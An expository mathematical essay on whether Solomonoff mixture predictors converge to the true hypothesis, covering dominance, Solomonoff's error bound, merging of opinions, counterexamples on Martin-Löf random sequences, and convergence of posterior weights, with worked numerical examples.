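# Do Solomonoff mixture predictors converge to the true hypothesis, and what follows for agents that act on them?

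## What is a Solomonoff mixture, and what could it mean for it to converge?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Given the beginning of a sequence of symbols, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol by taking a weighted average of the forecasts of every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Hypotheses with short programs start with more weight, and hypotheses that forecast the observed symbols well gain weight as the sequence grows. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) first set out the theory in a 1960 technical report and then published it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964).

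Solomonoff mixtures address an old problem in statistics. Bayes' rule specifies how a forecaster should revise probabilities as data come in, but not the starting probabilities (the prior). Solomonoff proposed a single prior for all problems. Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that this prior can replace any computable one and yield almost the same predictions, but that no program can compute it. Solomonoff acknowledged in his abstract that his paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, made the framework precise around 1970.

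Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that bit sequences are a broad subject, because questions about tomorrow's weather, the label of an image or the next point on a curve can all take the form "what comes next in this sequence?"

### Mixtures and how they update

Let x be the finite string of bits seen so far, and let xb be the same string with one more bit b at the end. A measure μ gives each string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. It has to satisfy two conditions: the empty string gets probability 1, and

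μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x),

because a sequence that begins with x must go on with either a 0 or a 1. The forecast for the next bit is then a ratio, μ(b | x) = μ(xb) / μ(x). A fair coin is the measure that gives every string of n bits the probability 2⁻ⁿ. The rule "always 1" is a measure too: it gives probability 1 to every string of ones and 0 to everything else. Strict laws and matters of chance therefore fit into the same format.

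Now take a countable class of hypotheses ν, and give each a prior weight w(ν) greater than 0, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture ξ is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

and its forecast for the next bit is ξ(b | x) = ξ(xb) / ξ(x). Writing out the sum shows what this forecast consists of. Define the posterior weight of ν as its share of the mixture after the data x:

w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x).

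Then ξ(b | x) = Σ w(ν | x) ν(b | x), so the mixture's forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts under their current weights. When the bit b arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis had given to b, and divides by the probability that the mixture had given to it:

w(ν | xb) = w(ν | x) · ν(b | x) / ξ(b | x).

A small case makes this concrete. Suppose there are three hypotheses: a fair coin, a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.9, and "always 1". Their prior weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Before any data, the mixture's probability for a 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.725. If a 1 arrives, the fair coin's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.725, or about 0.345. On the data 1, 1, 0 the whole calculation runs like this:

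| Data so far | Weight of fair coin | Weight of 0.9 coin | Weight of "always 1" | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.797 |
| 1, 1 | 0.216 | 0.351 | 0.433 | 0.857 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.755 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.598 |

After two ones, "always 1" has the largest weight. The 0 then refutes it, and its weight stays at zero because updating only multiplies weights. The biased coin gave that 0 a probability of only 0.1, so it loses heavily, and the fair coin ends up with three quarters of the total weight. The ratio between two weights changes only when the two hypotheses give the observed bit different probabilities. Each 1 multiplies the ratio of the fair coin's weight to the biased coin's by 5/9, and each 0 multiplies it by 5. The last forecast, 0.598, matches neither surviving hypothesis.

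### Dominance

No term in the sum that defines ξ(x) is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x), for every hypothesis ν and every string x.

This property is called dominance, and the line above proves it in full. In the three-coin case, the fair coin gives the string 110 a probability of 1/8, so the mixture must give it at least 1/16, or 0.0625, and it actually gives it 0.08275.

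The inequality is useful because w(ν) does not depend on the length of the string. After a thousand tosses, the observed string has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the fair-coin hypothesis and at least half of that under the mixture. For a class of measures, the inequality also extends from strings to events, which are statements about the whole sequence such as "every second bit is 0". Any event that has positive probability under some hypothesis in the class therefore has positive probability under the mixture.

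Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, remark that the standard convergence proof requires only dominance. Many accounts present Solomonoff's theory as vindicating Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, objects that the proven reliability comes from dominance, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. He seems to be right about convergence itself, since any positive weights are enough for it, though the choice of weights determines the size of the fraction w(ν).

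### The universal mixture

Three coins make a toy class, but a universal predictor needs a class that leaves out as little as possible. Solomonoff required only that the hypotheses be computable. A measure μ is computable if some program, given a string x and a margin of error, halts with a number within that margin of μ(x). K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on a chosen universal machine, one that can imitate every other machine. Each program has to mark its own end, so that none is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−K(μ)) then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior weights. A hypothesis whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight.

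The obvious class would be all computable measures. Solomonoff considered this mixture in 1964 and, as Sterkenburg points out, noted that it was not itself computable. No computable measure can dominate all the others, by a short argument that Sterkenburg traces to Hilary Putnam. Given any computable measure p, a program can build a sequence by computing p's forecast at each step and appending a bit to which p gives probability at most 1/2. The measure that puts probability 1 on this sequence is therefore computable. But p gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of 1.

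Levin's way out was to ask for less. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce an endless series of rising lower bounds that approach its value, without ever showing how close they have come. For measures this relaxation gains nothing, as Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, explains. The probabilities of all strings of one length add up to 1, so lower bounds on all the other strings give an upper bound on this one, and the measure turns out to be computable after all. The second thing to relax is therefore the requirement that the probabilities add up. A semimeasure satisfies only

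ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x),

and may give the empty string less than 1.

The missing probability is the chance that a machine's output stops. A monotone machine reads input bits from left to right and writes output bits that it can never erase. For example, one such machine prints 11 and then reads a single input bit. If that bit is 0, it runs forever and prints nothing more; if the bit is 1, it copies the rest of its input to the output. When the input comes from fair coin tosses, the output is certain to begin with 11, while 110 and 111 have a probability of 1/4 each. The remaining 1/2 is the probability that the output stops after 11. No program can identify in advance all the machines whose output will stop, but a program can list all monotone machines, including those. Levin proved that these machines, run on coin tosses, generate precisely the lower semicomputable semimeasures (apart from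 a technicality about the empty string). Zvonkin and Levin's survey *The Complexity of Finite Objects* gives the absence of a universal computable measure as one reason for introducing the weaker notion of a semimeasure.

There are two standard ways to build the universal mixture M. Solomonoff's construction feeds coin tosses to a universal monotone machine U and takes M(x) to be the probability that the output begins with x:

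M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print x, possibly with more bits after it, and that contain no shorter program which already does so. Any particular 20-bit program comes up with a probability of about one in a million, which is how short programs come to count for more. The other construction, which Wood and colleagues credit to Levin, takes the weighted sum directly:

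M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where ν runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures and K(ν) is now the length of the shortest program that generates the rising lower bounds for ν. The two recipes define the same class of priors, so M can stand for either. Dominance now reads M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

M belongs to its own class: it is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. It is never quite a measure, because for every x some programs print x and then nothing else, so that M(x0) + M(x1) is always less than M(x). Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale the two forecasts at each step until they add up to 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the rescaled version as

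M_norm(xb) = M_norm(x) · M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Hutter notes that it keeps dominance but is no longer lower semicomputable.

It is debatable whether a predictor needs semimeasures at all. Hutter grants that, for prediction, it is not important that a mixture belong to its own class. Sterkenburg goes further and argues that anyone who accepts a predictor that no program can run might as well mix over the computable measures alone, which gives forecasts that add up to 1 and rests on a more natural assumption about where data come from. This seems correct for convergence, since dominance holds for every countable class. The advantage of including semimeasures is that a program can approximate the resulting mixture from below.

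### Four things that might converge

Suppose that one measure μ in the class, the true hypothesis, generates the data. The assumption that μ has positive prior weight is called realizability, or a grain of truth. Convergence claims then usually hold "with μ-probability 1", which means on all sequences except a set with probability 0 under μ. For example, a fair coin could show nothing but ones, but theorems of this kind don't cover that sequence.

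Under these assumptions, "the mixture converges to the truth" could be a claim about any of four quantities, and the answers differ.

The weakest claim is that the difference between the predictions ξ(1 | x) and μ(1 | x) goes to 0 as x grows. If the fair coin were the true source in the three-coin case, the last column of the table would have to approach 0.5.

One can also ask whether the probabilities of events converge. An event may depend on infinitely many future bits, so small errors in forecasting each bit can add up. After t ones in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives probability (t+1)/(t+2) to another 1, which tends to 1 as t grows. Multiplying the forecasts for n further ones gives (t+1)/(t+n+1), which tends to 0 as n grows. So someone who follows the rule becomes nearly certain of each next 1 but still gives probability zero to all future bits being 1. Laplace's rule averages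 over a continuum of possible coins, not a countable class, so the example settles nothing about ξ. It does show that a predictor can forecast the next bit well and still give poor probabilities to events that depend on infinitely many bits. ξ and μ merge when the probabilities they give to all future events converge.

The posterior weight w(μ | x) is a different quantity. If it converged to 1, the mixture would have singled out the true hypothesis from its rivals, which is what many readers will take "converges to the truth" to mean. The terms used in the literature can be confusing. Hutter writes that the "posterior" of M converges to that of μ, but he means the probability of the next symbol, not the weight of a hypothesis. Wood and colleagues write that the Bayesian mechanism converges to the true environment, which could mean either.

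The last sense of convergence concerns the value of an agent's actions. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, both of which may depend on what it did. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that only predictions matter for making decisions, not the models behind them, and that Solomonoff's predictor combined with decision theory would amount to intelligence. Hutter's agent AIXI combines the two by choosing the actions that maximise expected reward under a universal mixture of environments. Convergence here would mean that the agent's expected future reward, calculated with the true μ, approaches the best that any course of action could still achieve. Unlike a passive predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it forecast, an agent gets no direct data on the results of actions it never tries.

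## Do the predictions converge to the true probabilities?

The predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 whenever the true hypothesis μ has positive prior weight. Solomonoff proved this in *Complexity-Based Induction Systems* (1978). His proof also puts a finite bound on the predictor's total error over the whole infinite sequence.

### The theorem and its proof

Let x be the string of bits before step t, and let e_t = ξ(1 | x) − μ(1 | x) be the mixture's error at that step. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, give Solomonoff's bound as

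Σ E[e_t²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w(μ)),

where the sum runs over all steps t = 1, 2, 3, … and E stands for the average over sequences drawn from μ. Take the three coins of the previous section and suppose that the fair coin is the true source. Its prior weight is 1/2, so the cap is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. The first toss contributes 0.051 to the sum and the second 0.045 on average, which leaves at most 0.25 for all the tosses after that.

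The proof compares the probabilities that μ and ξ give to the whole string seen so far. Define the relative entropy after n bits as

D_n = E[ln(μ(x₁…x_n) / ξ(x₁…x_n))].

By dominance, the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/w(μ), so D_n ≤ ln(1/w(μ)) for every n. Realizability is needed here because if w(μ) were 0, the bound would be infinite and the theorem trivial.

Next, split D_n into single steps. The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts for its successive bits, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per bit. Averaging the term for step t over the next bit, with x fixed, gives

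d_t = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p = μ(1 | x) and q = ξ(1 | x). This step relies on the assumption that the data really come from μ, since the next bit has to be 1 with probability p. It also needs μ to be a measure, so that 0 has probability 1 − p. It does not need the bits to be independent, because p may depend on the entire past. The result is D_n = E[d_1] + … + E[d_n].

What remains is to show that d_t ≥ 2(p − q)², a case of Pinsker's inequality. Hold p fixed and look at the difference d_t − 2(p − q)² as q varies. It is 0 at q = p. Its derivative with respect to q is

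(q − p) · [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4],

and the bracket is never negative, since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. The difference therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, so it is nowhere below 0. Adding up the steps gives 2 Σ E[e_t²] ≤ ln(1/w(μ)), which is the theorem.

The proof also covers the universal mixture M, which is a mixture of semimeasures. The forecast of such a mixture for a 0 may be smaller than 1 − q, and that smaller number then replaces 1 − q in the second term of d_t. Dividing by a smaller number makes the term larger, so the inequality still holds.

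The sum of the squared errors has a finite expected value, so the sum is finite with μ-probability 1. When the sum is finite, the errors must tend to 0, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities. Computability is needed only to guarantee that μ is on the list of hypotheses and has positive weight.

### Worked numbers for a truth of 100 bits

With the universal weights w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), the cap becomes ½ K(μ) ln 2. (For other versions of M, the cap also includes a constant that depends on the machine.) If K(μ) = 100, about the information in twelve characters of plain text, the prior weight of μ is less than one in 10³⁰. Yet ln(1/w(μ)) is only 69.3, so the summed expected squared error is at most 34.7. Each step with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps over an infinite future is at most about 3,470. Each further bit in K(μ) raises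 this bound by about 35.

An average can conceal a small chance of something much worse. Hutter and Muchnik close most of this gap with a different measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance

h_t = (√ξ(0 | x) − √μ(0 | x))² + (√ξ(1 | x) − √μ(1 | x))².

They prove that the sum of the h_t exceeds ln(1/w(μ)) + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). If ξ's forecasts add up to 1, h_t is at least as large as the squared error. In that case, for the 100-bit truth, the chance of 8,000 or more steps with an error above 0.1 is below 0.7 percent. The expected count of 3,470 alone gives only a bound of 44 percent.

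When μ is deterministic, meaning that it gives probability 1 to a single sequence, no averages are needed. The mixture's probability for the first n bits of that sequence is the product of its forecasts for the correct bits. By dominance, this product never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each step at which the correct bit gets a probability of less than 1/2 more than halves the product, so there can be at most 100 such steps. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also shows that the probabilities the mixture assigns to wrong bits add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)), which is 69.3 here. This follows from applying the inequality 1 − z ≤ −ln z to each forecast z for a correct bit.

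No other predictor could do much better in general. Hutter remarks that, by a counting argument, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable for most μ. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences that consist of 100 arbitrary bits followed by zeros forever. Any guessing rule gets 50 of the arbitrary bits wrong on average over these sequences, and most of the sequences have no program much shorter than 100 bits.

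### How many wrong guesses

Often a forecaster has to commit to a guess. Suppose that it always names the bit with the higher probability, and compare it with an informed forecaster who does the same with the true μ. Let L_ξ and L_μ be their expected numbers of wrong guesses in the first n steps. Hutter proves that

√L_ξ ≤ √L_μ + √(2 ln(1/w(μ))).

For the 100-bit truth the last term is 11.8. If the informed forecaster makes a million mistakes, the mixture makes at most about 1,023,700, or 2.4 percent more, and the ratio of the two numbers tends to 1 as the mistakes accumulate. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same bound with the square roots multiplied out. On a computable sequence, where the informed forecaster makes no mistakes, the formula gives a bound of about 1.4 wrong guesses per bit of program, or 139 in this example. The halving argument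 gives a slightly better bound of 100, because the mixture guesses wrong only when it gave the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2.

The general formula can be very loose. Suppose a coin shows 1 with probability 0.9, and describing it takes 100 bits. The informed forecaster always guesses 1 and makes about a million mistakes in ten million tosses. The mixture guesses differently only when its forecast for a 1 is 0.5 or less, which is an error of at least 0.4. By Solomonoff's theorem, the expected number of such steps is at most 34.7/0.16, or about 217, and each adds 0.8 mistakes on average. The mixture therefore makes at most about 173 extra mistakes on average, while the general formula allows 23,700. The formula is this loose because it also covers sources whose probabilities stay close to 1/2, where even a tiny error can change the guess.

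Hutter's inequality holds for any losses between 0 and 1, not only a loss of 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one. For example, the loss might be 0.2 for carrying an umbrella and 1 for getting wet. The inequality assumes that the guesses don't affect what comes next, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

### All future events at once

Solomonoff's bound on squared next-bit errors does not by itself rule out the kind of failure that Laplace's rule shows. Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have squares that add up to about 1.64, but the errors themselves add up to infinity. Events that depend on infinitely many bits require a different theorem.

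In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), published two years before Solomonoff's journal paper, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that ξ merges with μ if μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ. Absolute continuity means that every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ. The two measures merge if, with μ-probability 1, the largest difference between ξ(A | x) and μ(A | x) over all events A tends to 0 as x grows. These events include ones that no finite amount of data could settle. Dominance implies absolute continuity, so every mixture of countably many measures merges with each measure in its class.

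Under dominance the reason is fairly easy to see. Let R(x) = μ(x)/ξ(x), which never exceeds 1/w(μ). If one averages the next value of R using the forecasts of ξ, the result is the present value:

ξ(0 | x) R(x0) + ξ(1 | x) R(x1) = (μ(x0) + μ(x1))/ξ(x) = R(x).

A quantity with this property is a martingale, and a standard theorem guarantees that a bounded martingale settles down to a limit with probability 1. The limit is positive on all sequences except a set with μ-probability 0. Now take any continuation y of the string x, however long. The ratio of the two forecasts for it is

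μ(y | x)/ξ(y | x) = R(xy)/R(x).

Once R has nearly settled, this ratio is close to 1 for almost all continuations, so the two hypotheses give nearly equal probabilities to any set of continuations.

The theorem does not apply to Laplace's rule because the rule gives no prior weight to the single hypothesis "always 1". Hutter shows that a simple change to the prior is enough to fix this. The new prior puts half its weight on "always 1" and spreads the other half evenly over all possible biases. After n ones in a row, the probability that every future bit is 1 is 0 under Laplace's rule but (n + 1)/(n + 2) under the new prior, which is 0.92 after ten ones and 0.99 after a hundred.

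The universal mixture M is not a measure, so one must first decide what happens to its missing probability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes ways of completing M to a measure and lists as a corollary that M merges in this strong sense with every computable measure. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem establishes merging only in the limit. It provides no finite bound like ½ ln(1/w(μ)), so it gives no estimate of how much data merging takes.

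### When the errors come

A cap on total error does not determine when the errors occur. In the 100-bit example, the 3,470 poor forecasts could all come within the first hour, or some could come only after a million years. Hutter concedes that, after a given number of observations, the total bounds guarantee nothing about the next observation.

He works out what M does in the simplest case, a sequence of ones. Let K(n) be the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. After n ones, M gives a 0 the probability

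M(0 | 1ⁿ) ≈ 2^(−K(n)),

up to a constant factor. Half of this is easy to explain. One way to produce the data and then a 0 is the program "print n ones, then a 0", which needs a description of n and a fixed number of further bits, so it contributes about 2^(−K(n)) to the mixture. Hutter's appendix proves the other half, that all the remaining programs together do not contribute much more.

For most numbers n, 2^(−K(n)) is at most about 1/n, so after about a million ones, M usually gives a 0 a probability of around one in a million or less. But some large numbers have short descriptions, such as 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰. If a 12-bit program could print it, M would give a 0 after that many ones a probability of the order of 1/4,096, some 250 times more than after a typical number of similar size. The probability of a 0 therefore rises again at every number with a short description, but these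 rises cannot be too large too often, because the probabilities of a 0 over all n have a finite sum.

M's probability for a 0 after n ones goes to 0 as n grows, but no program can compute, for every k, a number n_k such that this probability stays below 2⁻ᵏ from n_k ones onwards. Suppose some program could. Printing n_k would then take only that program plus a description of k, which needs at most about 2 log₂ k bits. M would therefore give a 0 after n_k ones a probability of at least the order of 1/k². For large k this is more than 2⁻ᵏ, which contradicts the assumption.

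Hutter admits that this looks odd and offers a partial defence. First, he argues that things do sometimes happen at special dates, citing the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. Second, he notes that we rarely know where a sequence started, for example how many days the sun has risen, and that averaging over the possible starting points would smooth out the peaks. The second reply seems better, but it changes the problem, because a predictor that receives the sequence from its first bit has an exact count of the bits so far.

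The peaks matter more for ratios than for differences. For the bits that occur, the ratio of M's forecast to the true probability also tends to 1, a result that Hutter and Muchnik attribute to Péter Gács. For the bits that do not occur, the ratio can grow without limit. In their example, the true probability of a 1 at step n is 1/(2n³), so an endless run of zeros has probability 0.45. On that run, the probability M assigns to a 1 is at least of order 1/n², which is too high by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. The difference still goes to 0, as Solomonoff's theorem requires, but someone who multiplies M's probability of a rare disaster by a very large loss would greatly overestimate the expected loss.

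Narrower classes allow firmer promises about timing. For a class of coins, Hutter gives a bound of the order of K(θ)/n on the expected squared Hellinger distance at step n, where θ is the coin's bias, though he leaves the proof to a later paper. For computable sources in general, he reports a bound on the error still to come after n bits:

(K(μ | x₁…x_n) + K(n)) ln 2,

plus a constant. Here K(μ | x₁…x_n) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it may read the data so far. His illustration is a sequence that repeats one picture for ever, where the picture takes a million bits to describe. The total bound would allow hundreds of thousands of errors. After the first picture, however, a very short program ("repeat what you have just seen") describes the source, and the remaining expected error is a small constant.

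### Probability 1 and individual random sequences

Convergence with μ-probability 1 means that the forecasts can fail only on a set of sequences with μ-probability 0, but it doesn't identify those sequences. If they were all atypical, such as an endless run of ones from a fair coin, the failures would not matter. One might hope to prove that the forecasts converge on every sequence that looks random under μ.

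Per Martin-Löf made "looks random" precise in 1966. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, such as checking that ones occur with the right long-run frequency. Levin found an equivalent condition, that the ratio M(x)/μ(x) stays below some constant for all initial strings x of the sequence. This means that no hypothesis in the universal class assigns these strings probabilities that exceed μ's by an unlimited factor. The sequence of all ones fails this condition for a fair coin, because μ(x) halves at every step while M(x) stays above a fixed positive number. A sequence drawn from μ is Martin-Löf random with probability 1.

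For some years researchers treated it as settled that the predictions converge to the true probabilities on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Then Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, asked whether this textbook theorem was true. Hutter and Muchnik later traced the error to a proof in the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi and constructed a counterexample.

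Their construction starts with a sequence α that is random for a fair coin. The nth bit of α is 0 if that choice makes M's probability for the first n bits at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. Because M's forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to at most 1, M's probability for the first n bits never exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, which is the probability under a fair coin. So α is Martin-Löf random by Levin's definition.

The construction also uses a hypothesis ν that spreads the fair coin's probability only over the sequences that come before α in dictionary order. Where α continues with 0 and then 1, any sequence that matches α up to that point but has a 1 in place of the 0 comes after α, so ν gives it no probability and predicts the 0 with certainty. In a random sequence, the pattern 01 begins at a quarter of all positions. ν is lower semicomputable because a program that computes increasingly tight lower bounds for M produces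 approximations to α that never move earlier in dictionary order.

Mixing the two, with 8/9 of the weight on ν and 1/9 on M, gives a new mixture that still dominates everything M dominates. It is therefore also universal, and Solomonoff's theorem applies to it. But whenever α continues with 01, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, while the true probability is 1/2. This happens infinitely often. It does not contradict the theorem, because a fair coin produces α with probability 0.

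Hutter and Muchnik also found two predictors, D and W, that do converge on every random sequence, for every computable μ. D is a mixture over the computable measures alone. W adds semimeasures that are almost measures up to some length and give probability 0 to everything longer. As the data grow, these semimeasures are ruled out one after another, and W's predictions approach D's. Unlike D, W is lower semicomputable. Neither is universal in Levin's sense, because neither dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures, but both dominate all computable measures, which is enough for Solomonoff's theorem. This lends some support to Sterkenburg's view that a predictor might as well leave semimeasures out.

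The drawback of W is that its weights shrink far faster than those in M. Hutter and Muchnik number the hypotheses and give number i the weight i⁻⁶2⁻ⁱ. If the true hypothesis is number one million, ln(1/w(μ)) is about 693,000 for W, but only about 28 plus a constant for M. They also could not establish any rate at which W converges to D on individual random sequences. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter's list of unsolved questions, names the convergence rate of W as the major problem left.

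The counterexample left open whether a well-chosen universal mixture would avoid the failure. In *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed that every universal mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence. A weaker version of the result has a short proof. Take the same α, built from the chosen M. Define a semimeasure that agrees with M along α, but gives probability 0 to a 1 wherever α has a 0. This semimeasure belongs to the universal class, and its posterior weight along α never changes because it matches M there. At each 0 in α, its forecasts for the two bits add up to less than 1. This keeps the sum of M's own forecasts below 1 by at least a fixed amount, so they cannot both approach 1/2.

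Lattimore and Hutter also prove, with much more work, that M's forecast for the bit that actually comes next fails to approach 1/2 on α, so the missing probability is not the only cause of the failure. They show that if the forecast did approach 1/2, one could describe α in fewer bits than a random sequence allows. Their theorem does not cover universal semimeasures that are not mixtures, and for those the question was still open in 2013.

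According to Lattimore and Hutter, Kenshi Miyabe showed in 2011 that every universal semimeasure converges on the 2-random sequences, which pass every randomness test a program could run if it had the answers to the halting problem. For a fair coin these sequences, too, have total probability 1, so the sequences on which convergence fails have total probability 0. The sequence α is not 2-random, because a program with those answers could compute it.

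Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), extends Hutter and Muchnik's counterexample, and the easier of Lattimore and Hutter's two theorems, from the fair coin to any computable measure whose forecasts all stay between ε and 1 − ε for some fixed ε > 0. Saarinen thinks this further weakens the case for Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal learner. That seems too strong for someone who only wants good forecasts of data drawn from μ, since the counterexample sequences together have probability 0 under μ. The results count against the stronger claim that M predicts correctly on every sequence that is typical of μ by M's own standard of randomness.

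## Does the posterior weight settle on the true hypothesis?

If the true hypothesis μ has positive prior weight, its posterior weight converges to a positive number with μ-probability 1. The limit is 1 in some cases, such as independent coin tosses, but for the universal mixture it is always less than 1. The predictions still converge to the true probabilities, because any remaining weight ends up on hypotheses whose predictions approach μ's.

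### Independent observations

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) covers a favourable case, in which the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each observation comes from the same distribution whatever the others were, as with tosses of one coin. The hypothesis class is countable, and no two hypotheses in it are the same distribution. If the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, its posterior weight then tends to 1 with probability 1, so from some point onwards it exceeds every other weight.

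With a single rival ν, this follows from the law of large numbers. The logarithm of μ(x)/ν(x) is a sum with one term per observation, and under μ every term has the same positive average, so the sum grows in proportion to the amount of data. If μ is a fair coin and ν is a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.9, twenty tosses with ten ones multiply the ratio of μ's weight to ν's by about 27,000.

Infinitely many rivals are harder to handle because each loses its posterior weight at its own rate, and conceivably there could always be some new rival with substantial weight. Bengio and colleagues rely on Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem to rule this out. Suppose we draw a hypothesis at random according to the prior weights and then draw an infinite i.i.d. sequence of data from it. The sequence's long-run frequencies reveal its source, and Doob's theorem implies that the posterior converges to the hypothesis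 drawn, except with probability 0 over both draws together. In a countable class, every hypothesis with positive weight has a positive chance of being drawn, so the posterior must converge with probability 1 whichever of them is true. This argument doesn't extend to a continuum of hypotheses, where each has probability 0 and convergence could fail for some of them without contradicting the theorem.

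The i.i.d. assumption is sufficient but not necessary, although Bengio and colleagues describe it as necessary. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, notes that the argument for i.i.d. data extends to stationary ergodic sources, whose statistics do not drift and show up in full in any one long sequence. Bengio and colleagues cite an example in which the posterior oscillates forever, but the true hypothesis there has prior weight 0, so the example shows a failure of realizability and not that i.i.d. data are necessary. Hutter adds that the argument extends essentially no further, and that much of life is not ergodic, since even one inattentive second in a car can have irreversible consequences.

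### The odds against the true hypothesis

For data of any kind, let ρ(x) be the sum of w(ν) ν(x) over all hypotheses ν other than μ. The odds against μ after the data x are

O(x) = ρ(x) / (w(μ) μ(x)),

and μ's posterior weight is 1/(1 + O(x)). If the next bit comes from μ, the average of the next odds is

μ(0 | x) O(x0) + μ(1 | x) O(x1) = (ρ(x0) + ρ(x1)) / (w(μ) μ(x)) ≤ O(x),

because the factor μ(xb) in each term cancels. The two sides are equal unless μ rules out one of the bits, whose term then drops out, or some of the rivals are semimeasures. A quantity that never rises on average is a supermartingale. In the three-coin case with a fair coin as the truth, the odds against it start at 1. They go to 1.9 after a 1 and to 0.1 after a 0, and the average of these is 1 again.

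By a standard theorem, a supermartingale that is never negative converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, apply this theorem to the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) for any class of measures or semimeasures that contains μ. The posterior weight of μ is its prior weight divided by this ratio, so the posterior weight converges to a positive limit with probability 1.

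The odds can tend to 0 even if their average never changes. With the three coins, the odds tend to 0 with probability 1, but their average stays at 1. At least half of the average after n tosses comes from the string of n ones, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ and gives odds above 2ⁿ/2.

Suppose for now that all the rivals are measures. Then μ's weight tends to 1 with μ-probability 1 exactly when ρ, the rest of the mixture, is singular to μ, meaning that some set of sequences has probability 1 under μ and 0 under ρ. In general, ρ splits into a part that is singular to μ and a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to μ, meaning that it gives no probability to any event that has probability 0 under μ. With μ-probability 1, the ratio of the singular part to μ(x) tends to 0, and the ratio of the other part to μ(x) tends to a limit whose average under μ is that part's whole weight. The odds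 against μ therefore vanish with μ-probability 1 exactly when the absolutely continuous part has zero weight, which means that ρ is singular to μ.

This gives another proof of the i.i.d. result. Under a fair coin, the fraction of ones converges to 1/2 with probability 1, and under any other coin it does so with probability 0. In general, for each i.i.d. rival ν, some set of sequences has probability 1 under μ and 0 under ν. The intersection of these sets over the countably many rivals still has probability 1 under μ, and it has probability 0 under every rival.

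### Where the rest of the weight goes

When the rest of the mixture is not singular to μ, some rivals keep part of the weight. They do no lasting harm to predictions, because a rival ν merges with μ on almost every sequence on which ν(x)/μ(x) tends to a positive limit. Hutter proves this lemma by restricting μ to those sequences. The restricted measure is absolutely continuous with respect to ν, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies. Each rival therefore either loses all its weight or merges with μ.

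It remains to check that weight does not keep shifting to later and later hypotheses on the list. Hutter groups together all the hypotheses after the first m. Suppose this group has a millionth of μ's prior weight. The ratio of the group's weight to μ's is again a supermartingale. By Jean Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at a has at most an a/b chance of ever reaching b. The group therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching a hundredth of μ's weight. As m grows, the group's prior weight tends to zero, and so does this chance.

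For measures, then, the limiting weights add up to 1 and lie only on hypotheses that merge with μ on the observed sequence. The argument also covers semimeasures if one treats the end of a machine's output as an extra symbol. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this method to turn M into a measure.

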